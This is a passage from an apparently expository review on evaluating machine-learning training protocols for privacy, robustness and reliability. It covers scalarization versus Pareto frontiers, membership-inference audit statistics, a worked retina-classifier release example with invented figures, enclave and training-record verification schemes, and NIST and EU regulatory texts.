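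However, no weighted sum can select Y. For any choice of weights, the totals for X and Z add up to 130, so at least one is 65 or more, but Y's total is always 62. On a graph of privacy against robustness, Y lies below the straight line from X to Z. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes an interface for decisions with several goals, calls such points "unsupported". If the whole frontier curves inwards like this, a weighted sum can select only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains. An evaluator using weighted sums would then always recommend an extreme protocol, whatever weights the hospitals chose.

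Other formulas can select Y. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) uses Chebyshev scalarization, which picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result is smallest. If the ideal is 90 on both properties and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 50 for X and Z but 28 for Y.

Steinle proposes drawing many sets of weights at random and reporting how often each model comes first. This shows how far a ranking depends on the weights, but it uses weighted sums, so Y would never come first. Even with up to 100 million draws, only 5 of the 11 TrustLLM models on the frontier ever came first, and only 4 of the 7 for DecodingTrust. Steinle concludes that the others should not count as trustworthy, and expects that with endless sampling every model on the frontier would eventually come first. Neither claim holds for a protocol like Y, which would never come first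 but may be exactly what a cautious buyer wants. Steinle acknowledges that the method can penalise frequent runners-up. Ernie, a Chinese language model, came second of 21 on TrustLLM under plain averaging but never came first when Steinle sampled the weights.

A frontier's main drawback is that it often rules out few protocols. If four properties were unrelated, one of two protocols would beat the other on all four only one time in eight. With eight properties, it would happen one time in 128. *E2A-Bench* (2026), which tests how models read financial charts, compared 20 models on four measures. Sixteen were on the frontier, and only about 2% of pairs could be ranked. A protocol may also be on the frontier only because of one lucky random seed.

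A frontier is more useful for showing how much improving one measurement worsens the others. In *Towards a Holistic Framework for Machine Learning Trustworthiness*, Rizk (2024) trained models for accuracy, privacy, robustness and fairness together and plotted the results. On the data used, accuracy, robustness and privacy conflicted much more than accuracy, fairness and privacy did. A developer could use such a plot to see which pair of goals needs a better method.

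### Setting a minimum for each property

A buyer can instead set a minimum score for each property and reject any protocol that falls below any of them. If the hospitals required at least 50 for both privacy and robustness, only Y would pass.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues for such minimums in software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a high average could hide errors in the amounts. The reasoning applies to any weighted average, because a property with 10% of the weight can fall from 100 to 0 and lower the combined score by only 10 points.

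Lonkar also requires a system to pass after allowing for sampling error. Suppose the hospitals will accept a protocol only if an attack succeeds on fewer than 1% of patients' records. If an auditor tests 100 randomly chosen records and the attack fails on all of them, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, the auditor would need to test about 300 records and see the attack fail on every one.

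Minimums have drawbacks too. A protocol that scores 49 fails and one that scores 51 passes, although the difference may be due to chance. If the hospitals demanded 65 on both properties, none of the available protocols would pass. Protocols also get no credit for exceeding the minimum.

Some formulas for a single score are designed to penalise weak spots. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for video generation, combines three scores using their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. Three scores of 0.6 have the same plain average as scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but the geometric means are 0.60 and 0.33. Using only the lowest score would be stricter, but would ignore any improvement in the others.

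*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) combines a weighted sum with a cap. Security carries only 8% of the weight in its score for AI agents, so without the cap an agent with no security could score 92 out of 100. If security or either of two other critical components scores below 30, the total cannot exceed 30. This keeps a high total from misleading readers who see only that number, but the evaluator still has to decide which components are critical.

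### Where a single score is useful

Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, report that trustworthiness scores are already starting to be used in compliance claims and procurement decisions. A buyer with thirty bids needs some way to rank them, and a published formula is easier to check and challenge than an official's overall impression. But developers may improve whatever raises the score with the least effort, such as by adding differential privacy with an ε too large to give meaningful protection. A buyer should therefore first apply minimum standards, and use a score only to rank the protocols that meet them.

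A score near a legal or contractual threshold also needs an error range. Sokolov and colleagues point out that evaluators usually compute all the components on the same test records, so an unlucky sample can affect several at once. In their simulations, 95% intervals that treated the components as independent contained the true combined score between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time, depending on how the components were related. Intervals built by resampling the same records for every component contained it between 94.1% and 97.1% of the time. These intervals describe one finished model, so an evaluator judging a protocol must also account for the variation between training runs.

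A single score works well as an alarm for changes over time. A company that reruns a protocol every month can investigate whenever the score falls by more than the usual variation between runs. It has to keep the tests, conversions and weights fixed, since changing any of them can move the score even if the models haven't changed. It should also set a separate alarm for each property, because a gain in robustness could cancel out a loss of privacy and leave the score unchanged.

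A single score also helps communicate results to people who will not read a table of attack rates, as long as the separate results appear beside it. It is least suitable for choosing between protocols with different weaknesses, such as P and Q, because the better choice depends on where the hospitals will use the model.

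## How should a joint evaluation be designed?

A joint evaluation should start from a decision, such as whether to release a particular model, and apply every test to the same set of trained models. The evaluator should choose the tests and limits before seeing any results. Each step below prevents an error that could reverse the decision.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Write down the decision and the threat model, including every version of the model an attacker could get | Approving a compressed model that is safe alone but exposes records to someone who also has the original |
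| Set the limits and the main analysis in advance | Picking the measure that favours one protocol after seeing the results |
| Change one ingredient at a time | Blaming compression for the effect of extra training |
| Compare at equal utility, and again at equal cost | Crediting a defence with privacy that comes only from a less accurate model |
| Repeat with several seeds | Mistaking a lucky run for a better protocol |
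| Use several kinds of attack, adapted to the protocol | Mistaking blocked gradients or scrambled confidences for safety |
| Vary the strength of the compression and of the attack | Generalising from one setting, when DP-SGD can stop a backdoor with 67 poisoned records but not one with 3,367 |
| Report the worst-affected records and groups | Hiding a few exposed patients in an average |
| Test the exact file that users will get | Approving a model that nobody will use |

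### Setting limits in advance

An evaluator can usually analyse the same data in several reasonable ways and get very different answers. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last stage of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, adding one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Their attack compared the new model with the official one, which had trained on the same data without the extra documents.

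The attack identified 3.8% of the documents the model had seen only once, at a 1% false-positive rate. Rescaling the score token by token raised this to 8.8%. Using a separate threshold for each kind of text raised the 3.8% to 16.5% and the 8.8% to 31.4%. Banaei and colleagues had specified only the first score in advance, and they label the other analyses exploratory. If nobody had fixed the analysis beforehand, a developer could accurately have quoted 3.8% and a critic 31.4% for the same model.

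The limit also has to suit the measure. Waheed and colleagues generally treat changes of less than 5 percentage points as insignificant. This is reasonable for an attack that is about 60% accurate, but it would make a rise in the true-positive rate from 0.2% to 1.5% count as insignificant, even though that rise exposes more than seven times as many people.

### Making a fair comparison

To isolate the effect of one ingredient, the evaluator keeps everything else the same, including the data. Aerni and colleagues trained all their defences on the same records, and they inserted the same canaries into the same runs whenever two experiments used the same type of canary. When two ingredients may interact, the evaluator needs four versions of the protocol: with neither, with each alone and with both. Testing data selection and pruning separately, for example, would not reveal that pruning does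 more harm after data selection.

Even a single change can have side effects that look like the effect of interest. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the new model also assigned higher probabilities to scientific papers it had never trained on, because it had trained on similar ones. This general gain was almost twice as large as the gain from training on a particular paper. The researchers could subtract the general gain because each pair included a held-out document.

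Comparisons at unequal accuracy can make a defence look better than it is, since a less accurate model often leaks less. Aerni and colleagues found that none of the earlier evaluations of the five defences they studied included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In their own comparison, they tuned every method to give as much privacy as it could with at least 88% accuracy.

The undefended model needs careful tuning too. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, standard measures against overfitting raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 94.1% and cut LiRA's true-positive rate, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, from 10.3% to 2.7%. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network with the same kinds of measures gave 97.0% accuracy and a true-positive rate of 0.5%. A new defence with a true-positive rate of 3% would seem effective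 if compared only with the first classifier, even though the other two have lower rates without it.

To match two protocols on accuracy, the evaluator adjusts a setting such as the amount of data or the length of training. Liu and colleagues matched their image classifiers on training accuracy as well, so that a difference in overfitting could not explain the results. But the adjusted setting can also affect leakage, as training set size may have in their pairs. This effect is easier to see if the evaluator measures each protocol at several settings and plots leakage against accuracy.

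A comparison at equal accuracy shows whether a method adds risk, but a buyer also has to work within hardware limits. If a camera has little memory, the realistic alternative to a large 4-bit network is a small full-precision network that fits in the same memory. The evaluator should therefore compare those two as well, even if their accuracy differs.

### Using several attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, compared seven membership inference attacks and found that they identified largely different members. Even when the same attack was run twice with different seeds, on average both runs identified fewer than 40% of the members that either run identified. On CIFAR-10, combining attacks achieved five times the true-positive rate of the best single attack at a 0.1% false-positive rate. An evaluator who runs only one attack once can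 therefore greatly underestimate the leakage.

Combining attacks can raise the false-positive rate. If an evaluator counts a record as exposed whenever any of five attacks flags it, and each attack wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, the combined false-positive rate can be as high as 0.5%. The evaluator should set the threshold on the combined result so that the whole procedure has a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

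A developer might also want a list of exposed patients, for example to remove their records. One run of an attack is a poor basis for such a list. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, two runs of LiRA at a very strict threshold agreed on about half of the records that either flagged, but twelve runs agreed on only 7.6% of the records that any of them flagged. Ranking the records by risk and taking the top few per cent gave more stable lists.

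For adversarial robustness, the evaluator should try at least one attack adapted to the compression, one that generates its adversarial images using the uncompressed model, and one that needs no gradients. The evaluator should report the accuracy that remains under the strongest attack, not the drop in accuracy.

### How many records and runs?

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 non-members allows one false positive, so a single odd photograph can set the threshold. With 10,000 non-members, it allows ten. That count varies by about its square root, 3.2, so the false-positive rate has a relative error of about 32%. Reducing the error to 10% requires 100,000 non-members.

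The CIFAR-10 test in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* had too few non-members to measure a false-positive rate of 0.001%, because that target allowed less than one false positive per model. Thresholds fitted to the model under attack therefore produced no false positives, so every claim of membership was automatically correct. A real attacker would have to set the threshold using shadow models. For the classifier with measures against overfitting, this gave an average false-positive rate of 0.033%, over 30 times the target. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, only 67% of the membership claims would be correct on average.

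An evaluator can also collect non-members from several training runs. Aerni and colleagues say the number of models multiplied by the number of canaries should be much larger than 1 divided by the false-positive rate (FPR). Their 64 models and 500 canaries give 32,000 guesses, about half of them on non-members. At 0.1% FPR, this allows 16 false positives, and the relative error is about 25%. The true error may be somewhat larger because guesses about the same canary in different runs are related.

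Detecting whether a whole collection was in the training data takes far fewer records. Banaei and colleagues calculated that, with their near-perfect comparison model, 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. If the only comparison model is the checkpoint from before the last training stage, it takes 87 pairs. An attacker might therefore be able to tell that a particular clinic took part in the retina project without being able to identify any of its patients.

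### Running many tests at once

If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, so a claim such as "pruning harms calibration" would need a p-value below 0.0025.

Suppose a model must pass every test to be released, and each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a model that breaks its limit. A model that breaks any limit then has at most a 5% chance of release, however many tests there are. But extra tests make it harder for good models to pass. A good model with a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent tests has only a 43% chance of passing all eight. The remedy is to test on more records, which makes each test more precise without loosening the limits.

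A developer who tests many candidates and releases whichever one passes is more likely to release a bad one. If 20 bad candidates each independently have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The developer should use separate data to choose one candidate before the test, or divide the 5% error allowance among the candidates. Similarly, if an evaluator measures 50 groups of patients, the lowest score will partly reflect bad luck, so the evaluator should confirm it on new records.

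### Example: releasing a 4-bit retina classifier

Suppose the hospitals run a full-precision retina classifier on their own server, having trained it using DP-SGD with a little noise. They are deciding whether to install a 4-bit version in cameras. A thief could copy the file from a stolen camera, and a dishonest employee could obtain both versions. The hospitals consider three candidates:

- the original with its weights rounded to 4 bits
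- the same 4-bit model after retraining on the private photographs without noise
- a full-precision network with an eighth as many weights, which takes up the same space as the 4-bit models

The rounding method needs sample photographs to choose its settings, and the hospitals use 1,024 from the training set. Zhang and colleagues followed the same rule in their study of quantization. If the hospitals used other patients' photographs, they would expose people whom the privacy test counts as non-members. (To keep a formal differential privacy guarantee, they would have to use public photographs instead.)

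The hospitals train the original network 64 times for the audit. They set aside 500 ordinary photographs and 500 mislabelled canaries, all from different patients, and add a random half of each set to the training data for every run. They make both 4-bit versions from each of the 64 models, so that the original and its two versions share the same data and seed. They then train the smaller network 64 times in the same way. The models they may release come from separate runs without canaries, because a medical device should not be trained on mislabelled photographs. The privacy results come from the audit runs, and the other results come from the models that may be released. The hospitals also repeat the other tests on ten of the audit models to check that the release run was not unusual.

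To test privacy, the evaluators use LiRA with shadow models compressed in the same way as the target, an attack that uses only the model's answers, and an attack that compares the original and compressed models. To test robustness, they use PGD adapted to the compressed model's rounding, adversarial images generated on the original model, and a random search.

All the numbers in the table are invented. Each figure in brackets is the worse end of a 95% confidence interval, and it must also be within the limit. The identification rates are at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

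| Measurement | Limit | Original | 4-bit, rounded | 4-bit, retrained | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 10,000 ordinary photographs | At least 91% | 92.0% | 91.6% (91.1%) | 91.9% | 90.2% |
| Detection of the rarest disease, 200 photographs | At least 85% | 90.0% | 88.5% (84.1%) | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy on 2,000 photographs from a new camera | At least 70% | 74.0% | 73.5% (71.6%) | 73.8% | 71.0% |
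| Calibration error | At most 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.035 (0.041) | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Accuracy on 1,000 photographs under the strongest attack | At least 35% | 41.0% | 40.0% (37.0%) | 39.5% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary records identified | At most 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% (0.4%) | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Canaries identified | At most 10% | 6% | 6% (8%) | 31% | 5% |
| Canaries identified using the original as well | At most 10% | – | 6% (8%) | 44% | 9% |

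The retrained model is the more accurate of the two 4-bit versions, but it breaks all three privacy limits. The hospitals can reject it without running another experiment to find out whether the missing noise or the extra training caused this. The smaller network is not accurate enough, so rounding a larger network is the better use of the camera's memory.

The rounded model's estimates are all within the limits, but its true detection rate for the rarest disease could be as low as 84.1%, so the hospitals cannot release it yet. Their plan allows one repeat of any unclear test on fresh photographs. Each attempt has about a 2.5% chance of passing a model that breaks the limit, so the chance over two attempts is at most about 5%. The hospitals collect 600 new photographs of the disease, and the model detects it in 531 of them. The estimated rate is again 88.5%, but the lower end of the interval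 is now about 86%, so they release the rounded model.

PGD without adaptation left the rounded model with 63% accuracy, which would have suggested that rounding made it much more robust. When the model was rounded to 3 bits, detection of the rarest disease fell to 61%. Because slightly coarser rounding can do so much damage, the hospitals decide to repeat the tests whenever the compression software changes. Publishing another version of the model would also require a new privacy test.

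### What large models make unaffordable

Few developers can train a large language model 64 times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, which serve the same purpose as shadow models, to run LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). Going from 128 reference models to 256 improved the attack by only 0.2%, but training even 128 is too expensive for the largest models. Repeating pre-training with new seeds, or with one ingredient changed, is also too expensive.

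Many other tests remain feasible. An evaluator can attack the finished model, measure its calibration, compress it in several ways and plant canaries for a one-run audit. An evaluator can also repeat only the later stages of training. Banaei and colleagues repeated a 50-billion-token stage that followed 4 trillion tokens of earlier pre-training, and used an already published model for comparison. When they compared their model with another published model with a different seed, the attack kept 92% of its advantage over guessing.

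Attacks that need less compute also help. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes changes to existing attacks that allow strong audits with only a few shadow models. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) trains an attack on fine-tuned transformers and applies it to other kinds of network without any shadow models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) predicts LiRA's true-positive rate from a simple loss attack. Across five sizes of GPT-2, the typical error was 1.8 percentage points. That may be accurate enough to identify a model that leaks badly, but not to enforce a limit of 0.5%.

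Testing a smaller model as a proxy is riskier when evaluating privacy, because leakage does not change steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues trained each model on an amount of data suited to its size and measured LiRA's AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
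| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

A developer who used the 489-million-parameter model as a proxy for the next size up would have expected almost no leakage. Some of this variation may come from chance differences between training runs. The number of passes through the data also matters. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, so a proxy should be trained for the same number of passes as the large model.

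Small models are better at predicting utility. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the choice of training data generally affected small and large models similarly, even when the large model used 175 times as much computation, although much smaller models sometimes failed as proxies. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small models can rank datasets badly at standard learning rates, but that at much lower rates their rankings correlated above 0.92 with those of large models. Both papers measured performance, so their results don't establish that a small model would rank training protocols correctly by leakage.

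A small proxy model is useful for finding bugs in privacy code and checking that an attack works. It can also provide some evidence about which of two protocols leaks more, if the same protocol leaks more at several model sizes. Showing that the large model meets a numerical limit requires at least one test on the large model.

That test should use the final version of the model, after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. When Banaei and colleagues applied OLMo's official version of this training, 89% of the average effect of having seen a document remained, and the attack kept 74% of its advantage over guessing. Testing only the earlier model would have correctly indicated leakage in the final one but overstated its extent.

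### Does joint evaluation spread effort too thinly?

A team with a fixed budget can test one property thoroughly or eight superficially. A superficial test can be worse than none if it makes people trust a weak model. Waheed and colleagues say they deliberately favoured breadth over depth when they built AMULET. For example, the library has one attack for adversarial examples and one for membership inference. Tramèr and colleagues' work on adversarial defences strengthens the objection to broad testing, since they found that each defence needs its own attack, which takes expert time.

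However, joint evaluation saves money on training, which is often the largest cost. In the retina example, the evaluator can use the same audit models to test privacy, robustness and calibration, while three separate teams would each have to train their own. The evaluator can also start with quick standard attacks on every property, then direct expert effort to where those attacks find a weakness, where earlier research suggests a side effect, or where failure would do the most harm under the threat model. The evaluator can reject a protocol if a quick attack succeeds, but can't approve it just because the quick attacks fail.

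A two-stage evaluation can still miss a weakness that only an expert would look for. The evaluator should therefore state how much effort went into testing each property, including which attacks were used and how they were adapted. If the evaluator can't afford to test a property properly, leaving its row of the table empty is better than filling it with the result of a weak attack.

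## How can outsiders check which protocol was used?

An evaluation of a protocol applies to a released model only if the developer used that protocol to train it. Suppose the hospitals pay a company to train the retina model using DP-SGD with ε = 2. The noise lowers accuracy, so the company has a reason to add less than it promised. The hospitals could not tell from the finished weights whether it had done so. A statistical privacy audit might expose a large leak, but an audit that finds nothing doesn't confirm that the company added the promised noise.

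Privacy claims can also be wrong by mistake. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) says that many academic papers don't apply differential privacy rigorously. It adds that DP-SGD alone is sometimes not enough in complex models, where components such as the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) also need attention. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 audit that reported that one component of Apple's differential privacy system ran with the protection switched off.

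In principle, a developer can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it followed a declared protocol without revealing the data. But Ge and colleagues report that this can increase the computation needed for training more than 1,000-fold, even for a model with only 10 million parameters. Two proposals from 2026 need far less computation because they recheck only a random sample of training steps.

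### Supervising private training from an enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that protects its programs and data even from the machine's operating system. An outsider can confirm remotely which program is running inside it. Running all of DP-SGD in an enclave on an ordinary processor would settle most doubts about which protocol was used, but in Ge and colleagues' tests on language models, this took 8 to 9 times as long as training on a graphics processor (GPU). Many GPUs already in use have no enclave.

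Ge and colleagues therefore leave the heavy computation to an ordinary GPU and use an enclave on the main processor to supervise it. They assume that the trainer controls the GPU and wants a more accurate model than honest private training would produce. Each training step goes as follows.

1. The GPU computes a gradient for each record in a batch chosen by the enclave, clips the gradients and submits their average.
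2. The enclave ends the run if this average is longer than the clipping limit, since an average of clipped gradients never can be.
3. The enclave then decides at random, with a probability of 10%, whether to check the step. If so, it recomputes the average from the same records and ends the run if the two results differ too much.
4. The enclave adds the noise and updates its own copy of the model.
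5. The enclave sends the GPU the random seed for the noise, so that the GPU can make the same update.

The trainer learns the noise only after submitting the average, so it can't choose an average that cancels the noise. The checks run in the background while training continues. If they all pass, the enclave releases the final model with a certificate.

Even when the trainer is honest, the two processors' results never match exactly, because they round numbers differently. A trainer could exploit any allowance for rounding by making a small forgery at every step. To limit this, the enclave adds up the differences it finds and ends the run when the total is too high. For GPT-2 models, a run has at most a 5% chance of passing if the forgeries hidden in the allowance total more than 9.5 times the clipping limit.

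With 10% of steps checked, fine-tuning two families of small language models took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than private training without supervision. Checks slowed the training of a CIFAR-10 image classifier much more, so Ge and colleagues timed it at lower rates. Training the classifier took 13% longer with 2% of steps checked and 31% longer with 5%.

If the enclave checks each step with probability p, a trainer who forges k steps escapes detection with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 10%, a trainer who forges 50 steps has a 0.5% chance of escaping. Ge and colleagues tested whether forging so few steps would be worthwhile. In their attacks, the trainer secretly trains a second model without noise and submits false gradients that push the supervised model towards it. With 50 forged steps, the gain was 2.3 points on one task and less than one point on all the others. There was no measurable extra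 leakage in two membership attacks on an image classifier and a classifier of shopping records.

A trainer can gain accuracy by forging more steps. At ε = 8, forging 120 of the 5,000 steps raised the image classifier's accuracy from 72.2% to 85.4%. If the enclave checked only 2% of steps, the trainer would have about a 9% chance of avoiding detection.

The certificate also doesn't prove the promised ε against every kind of cheating. Ge and colleagues estimate that M forged steps out of T, in training on N records, could in the worst case multiply ε by about

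√(1 + (M/T) × (4N² − 1)).

For the image classifier, with 40,000 records and 5,000 steps, a single forged step could multiply ε by about 1,100. If 10% of steps were checked, the forged step would have a 90% chance of escaping detection. A dishonest employee might use such a step to leak one patient's record through the model. Ge and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a trainer who only wants better accuracy has no reason to do this. But the certificate then depends on an assumption about the trainer's motives, while differential privacy is meant to hold regardless of motive.

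Even an honest run could get a certificate for the wrong ε. In the language-model experiments, the trainer shuffled the records and split them into batches of fixed size, but calculated ε as if each record had entered each batch independently. Ge and colleagues describe this as common practice, but the calculation doesn't prove the stated ε for shuffled batches. Including several photographs from one patient would also weaken that patient's guarantee, and the enclave can't detect this. The analysis doesn't cover timing leaks that might reveal which steps the enclave will check, or attacks that don't involve the submitted gradients.

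### A checked record of training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a way for outsiders to check which data a developer used, for example to confirm that a model did not train on benchmark questions. The method needs no enclave. A program runs alongside training and produces a signed record called a witness. The paper assumes that the trainer controls the training code, data, memory and storage, but can't break standard cryptography or tamper with the recording program. The program does the following for each update.

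1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's internal state and the batch of data.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. It uses these entries and a secret key to compute a random-looking number, which selects about 1% of updates for checking.
4. It repeats each selected update with the declared training code and compares the results.
5. It signs the entries and links them to the previous ones, so that nobody can later insert or remove an update unnoticed.

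An outsider needs the record, the starting weights and the final model, but doesn't have to repeat the training or see the training code. The outsider checks that the signatures are valid, that each update starts where the last one ended, and that the released model matches the record. Anyone can also search the record for a particular passage of text, although a paraphrase would not match. When 1% of updates were checked, making the record slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter language model by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

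The table gives the chance of catching a trainer at the two proposals' checking rates, assuming that checking a forged step always detects the forgery.

| Forged steps | Ge and colleagues, 10% checked | Liu and Sharma, 1% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Liu and Sharma report detecting undeclared data with near certainty when there is enough of it to poison a model. But they spread that data evenly over the run, so it affected many updates. A trainer who packed a set of test questions into ten batches would have about a 90% chance of escaping detection.

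Some changes to the weights don't change their fingerprint, because the program computes it by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashing the result. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter a minimum number of weights. For example, if the fingerprint reduces each row of 4,096 weights to 41 numbers, the change must alter at least 42 weights in any row it affects. The program also compares one randomly chosen weight in each checked update, but it would almost never pick one of those 42 out of two billion. The proof therefore gives almost no protection against a change designed to keep the fingerprint the same. However, when Liu and Sharma tried to construct such changes for a 100-million-parameter model, the fingerprint detected every attempt shown in their plots.

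The method also works only if the trainer cannot tamper with the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program's code and call its security an engineering assumption. They asked an AI agent running Kimi K3 to forge a record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit. One failed attempt is weak evidence about what a determined developer could do.

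The model may also have been trained on undeclared data before the recorded training started. Liu and Sharma assume that outsiders would notice this by inspecting the starting weights, which is hard in practice. The risk is smaller when the trainer starts from a public model made by someone else, as in the retina project.

For medical data, a searchable record would be a privacy problem. Anyone with the record and a copy of a patient's file could look up whether the file was in the training data, without a membership attack. The method is also less suited to checking differential privacy, because the trainer can supply the random seeds and could try many until one produced convenient noise. In Ge and colleagues' design, the enclave determines the noise. The enclave would therefore be the better choice for the hospitals, and the training record for a public language-model benchmark.

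Both methods certify the weights at the end of a run. If an engineer then rounds those weights to 4 bits, the file in the camera no longer matches the certificate. An inspector who has the certified weights could repeat the rounding and compare the files, as long as the rounding involves no randomness. A certificate for one run also doesn't show whether the company trained twenty models and released the best one, a practice that can weaken a privacy guarantee.

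### What official texts ask for

Three official texts are relevant to these questions: guidelines from NIST, an opinion from the European Data Protection Board and Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. They cover different subjects, and none requires a developer to test privacy, robustness and reliability together on the same model.

The NIST guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, help organisations judge claims about differential privacy, such as NIST's example of a software vendor promising that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. The draft, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), explains that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if they protect different units, such as a single record and everything a person contributed. It says that differential privacy, like cryptography, is easy to implement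 incorrectly, and recommends using existing software libraries where possible. It also warns that a breach of the raw data would nullify the guarantee.

The draft covers losses of accuracy and the risk of magnifying bias, but has no section on adversarial robustness. Near and Darais describe it as a first step towards standards that would make certifying systems possible. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version in March. It is guidance, so developers have no legal duty to follow it.

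NIST may also host a public registry of differential privacy deployments, which Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*. The open-source project OpenDP already runs a version with more than 30 entries. A registry would let the hospitals compare a company's ε with those of similar projects, but an entry doesn't prove that the company ran the software as described.

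In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024, which addresses when a model counts as anonymous and so falls outside EU data protection law. A model trained on personal data qualifies only if the likelihood that someone could extract that data from it, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant, given all the means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators decide case by case, and the opinion sets no maximum ε or attack success rate.

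Under the opinion, the procedure counts as evidence about the model. Regulators may consider how the developer selected the data, whether it used differential privacy, and whether it built the model as planned. Audits and code reviews can help establish the last of these. Regulators may also consider how well the model resists attacks such as membership inference and model inversion. A developer could meet all of these criteria without testing whether the privacy measures had made the model easier to fool.

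Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and covers both the finished system and how the developer builds it. These systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The developer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no numerical limits and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

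These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which would probably include the hospitals' camera.

Article 15 lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, but a developer could test each one separately. Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to requiring a joint evaluation, because developers must consider how the measures they take to meet the Act's different requirements may affect one another. A developer that retrained a compressed model to recover accuracy would have reason under Article 9 to check whether the retraining had made the model leak more information about its training data,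 though the article does not specify an experiment for this.
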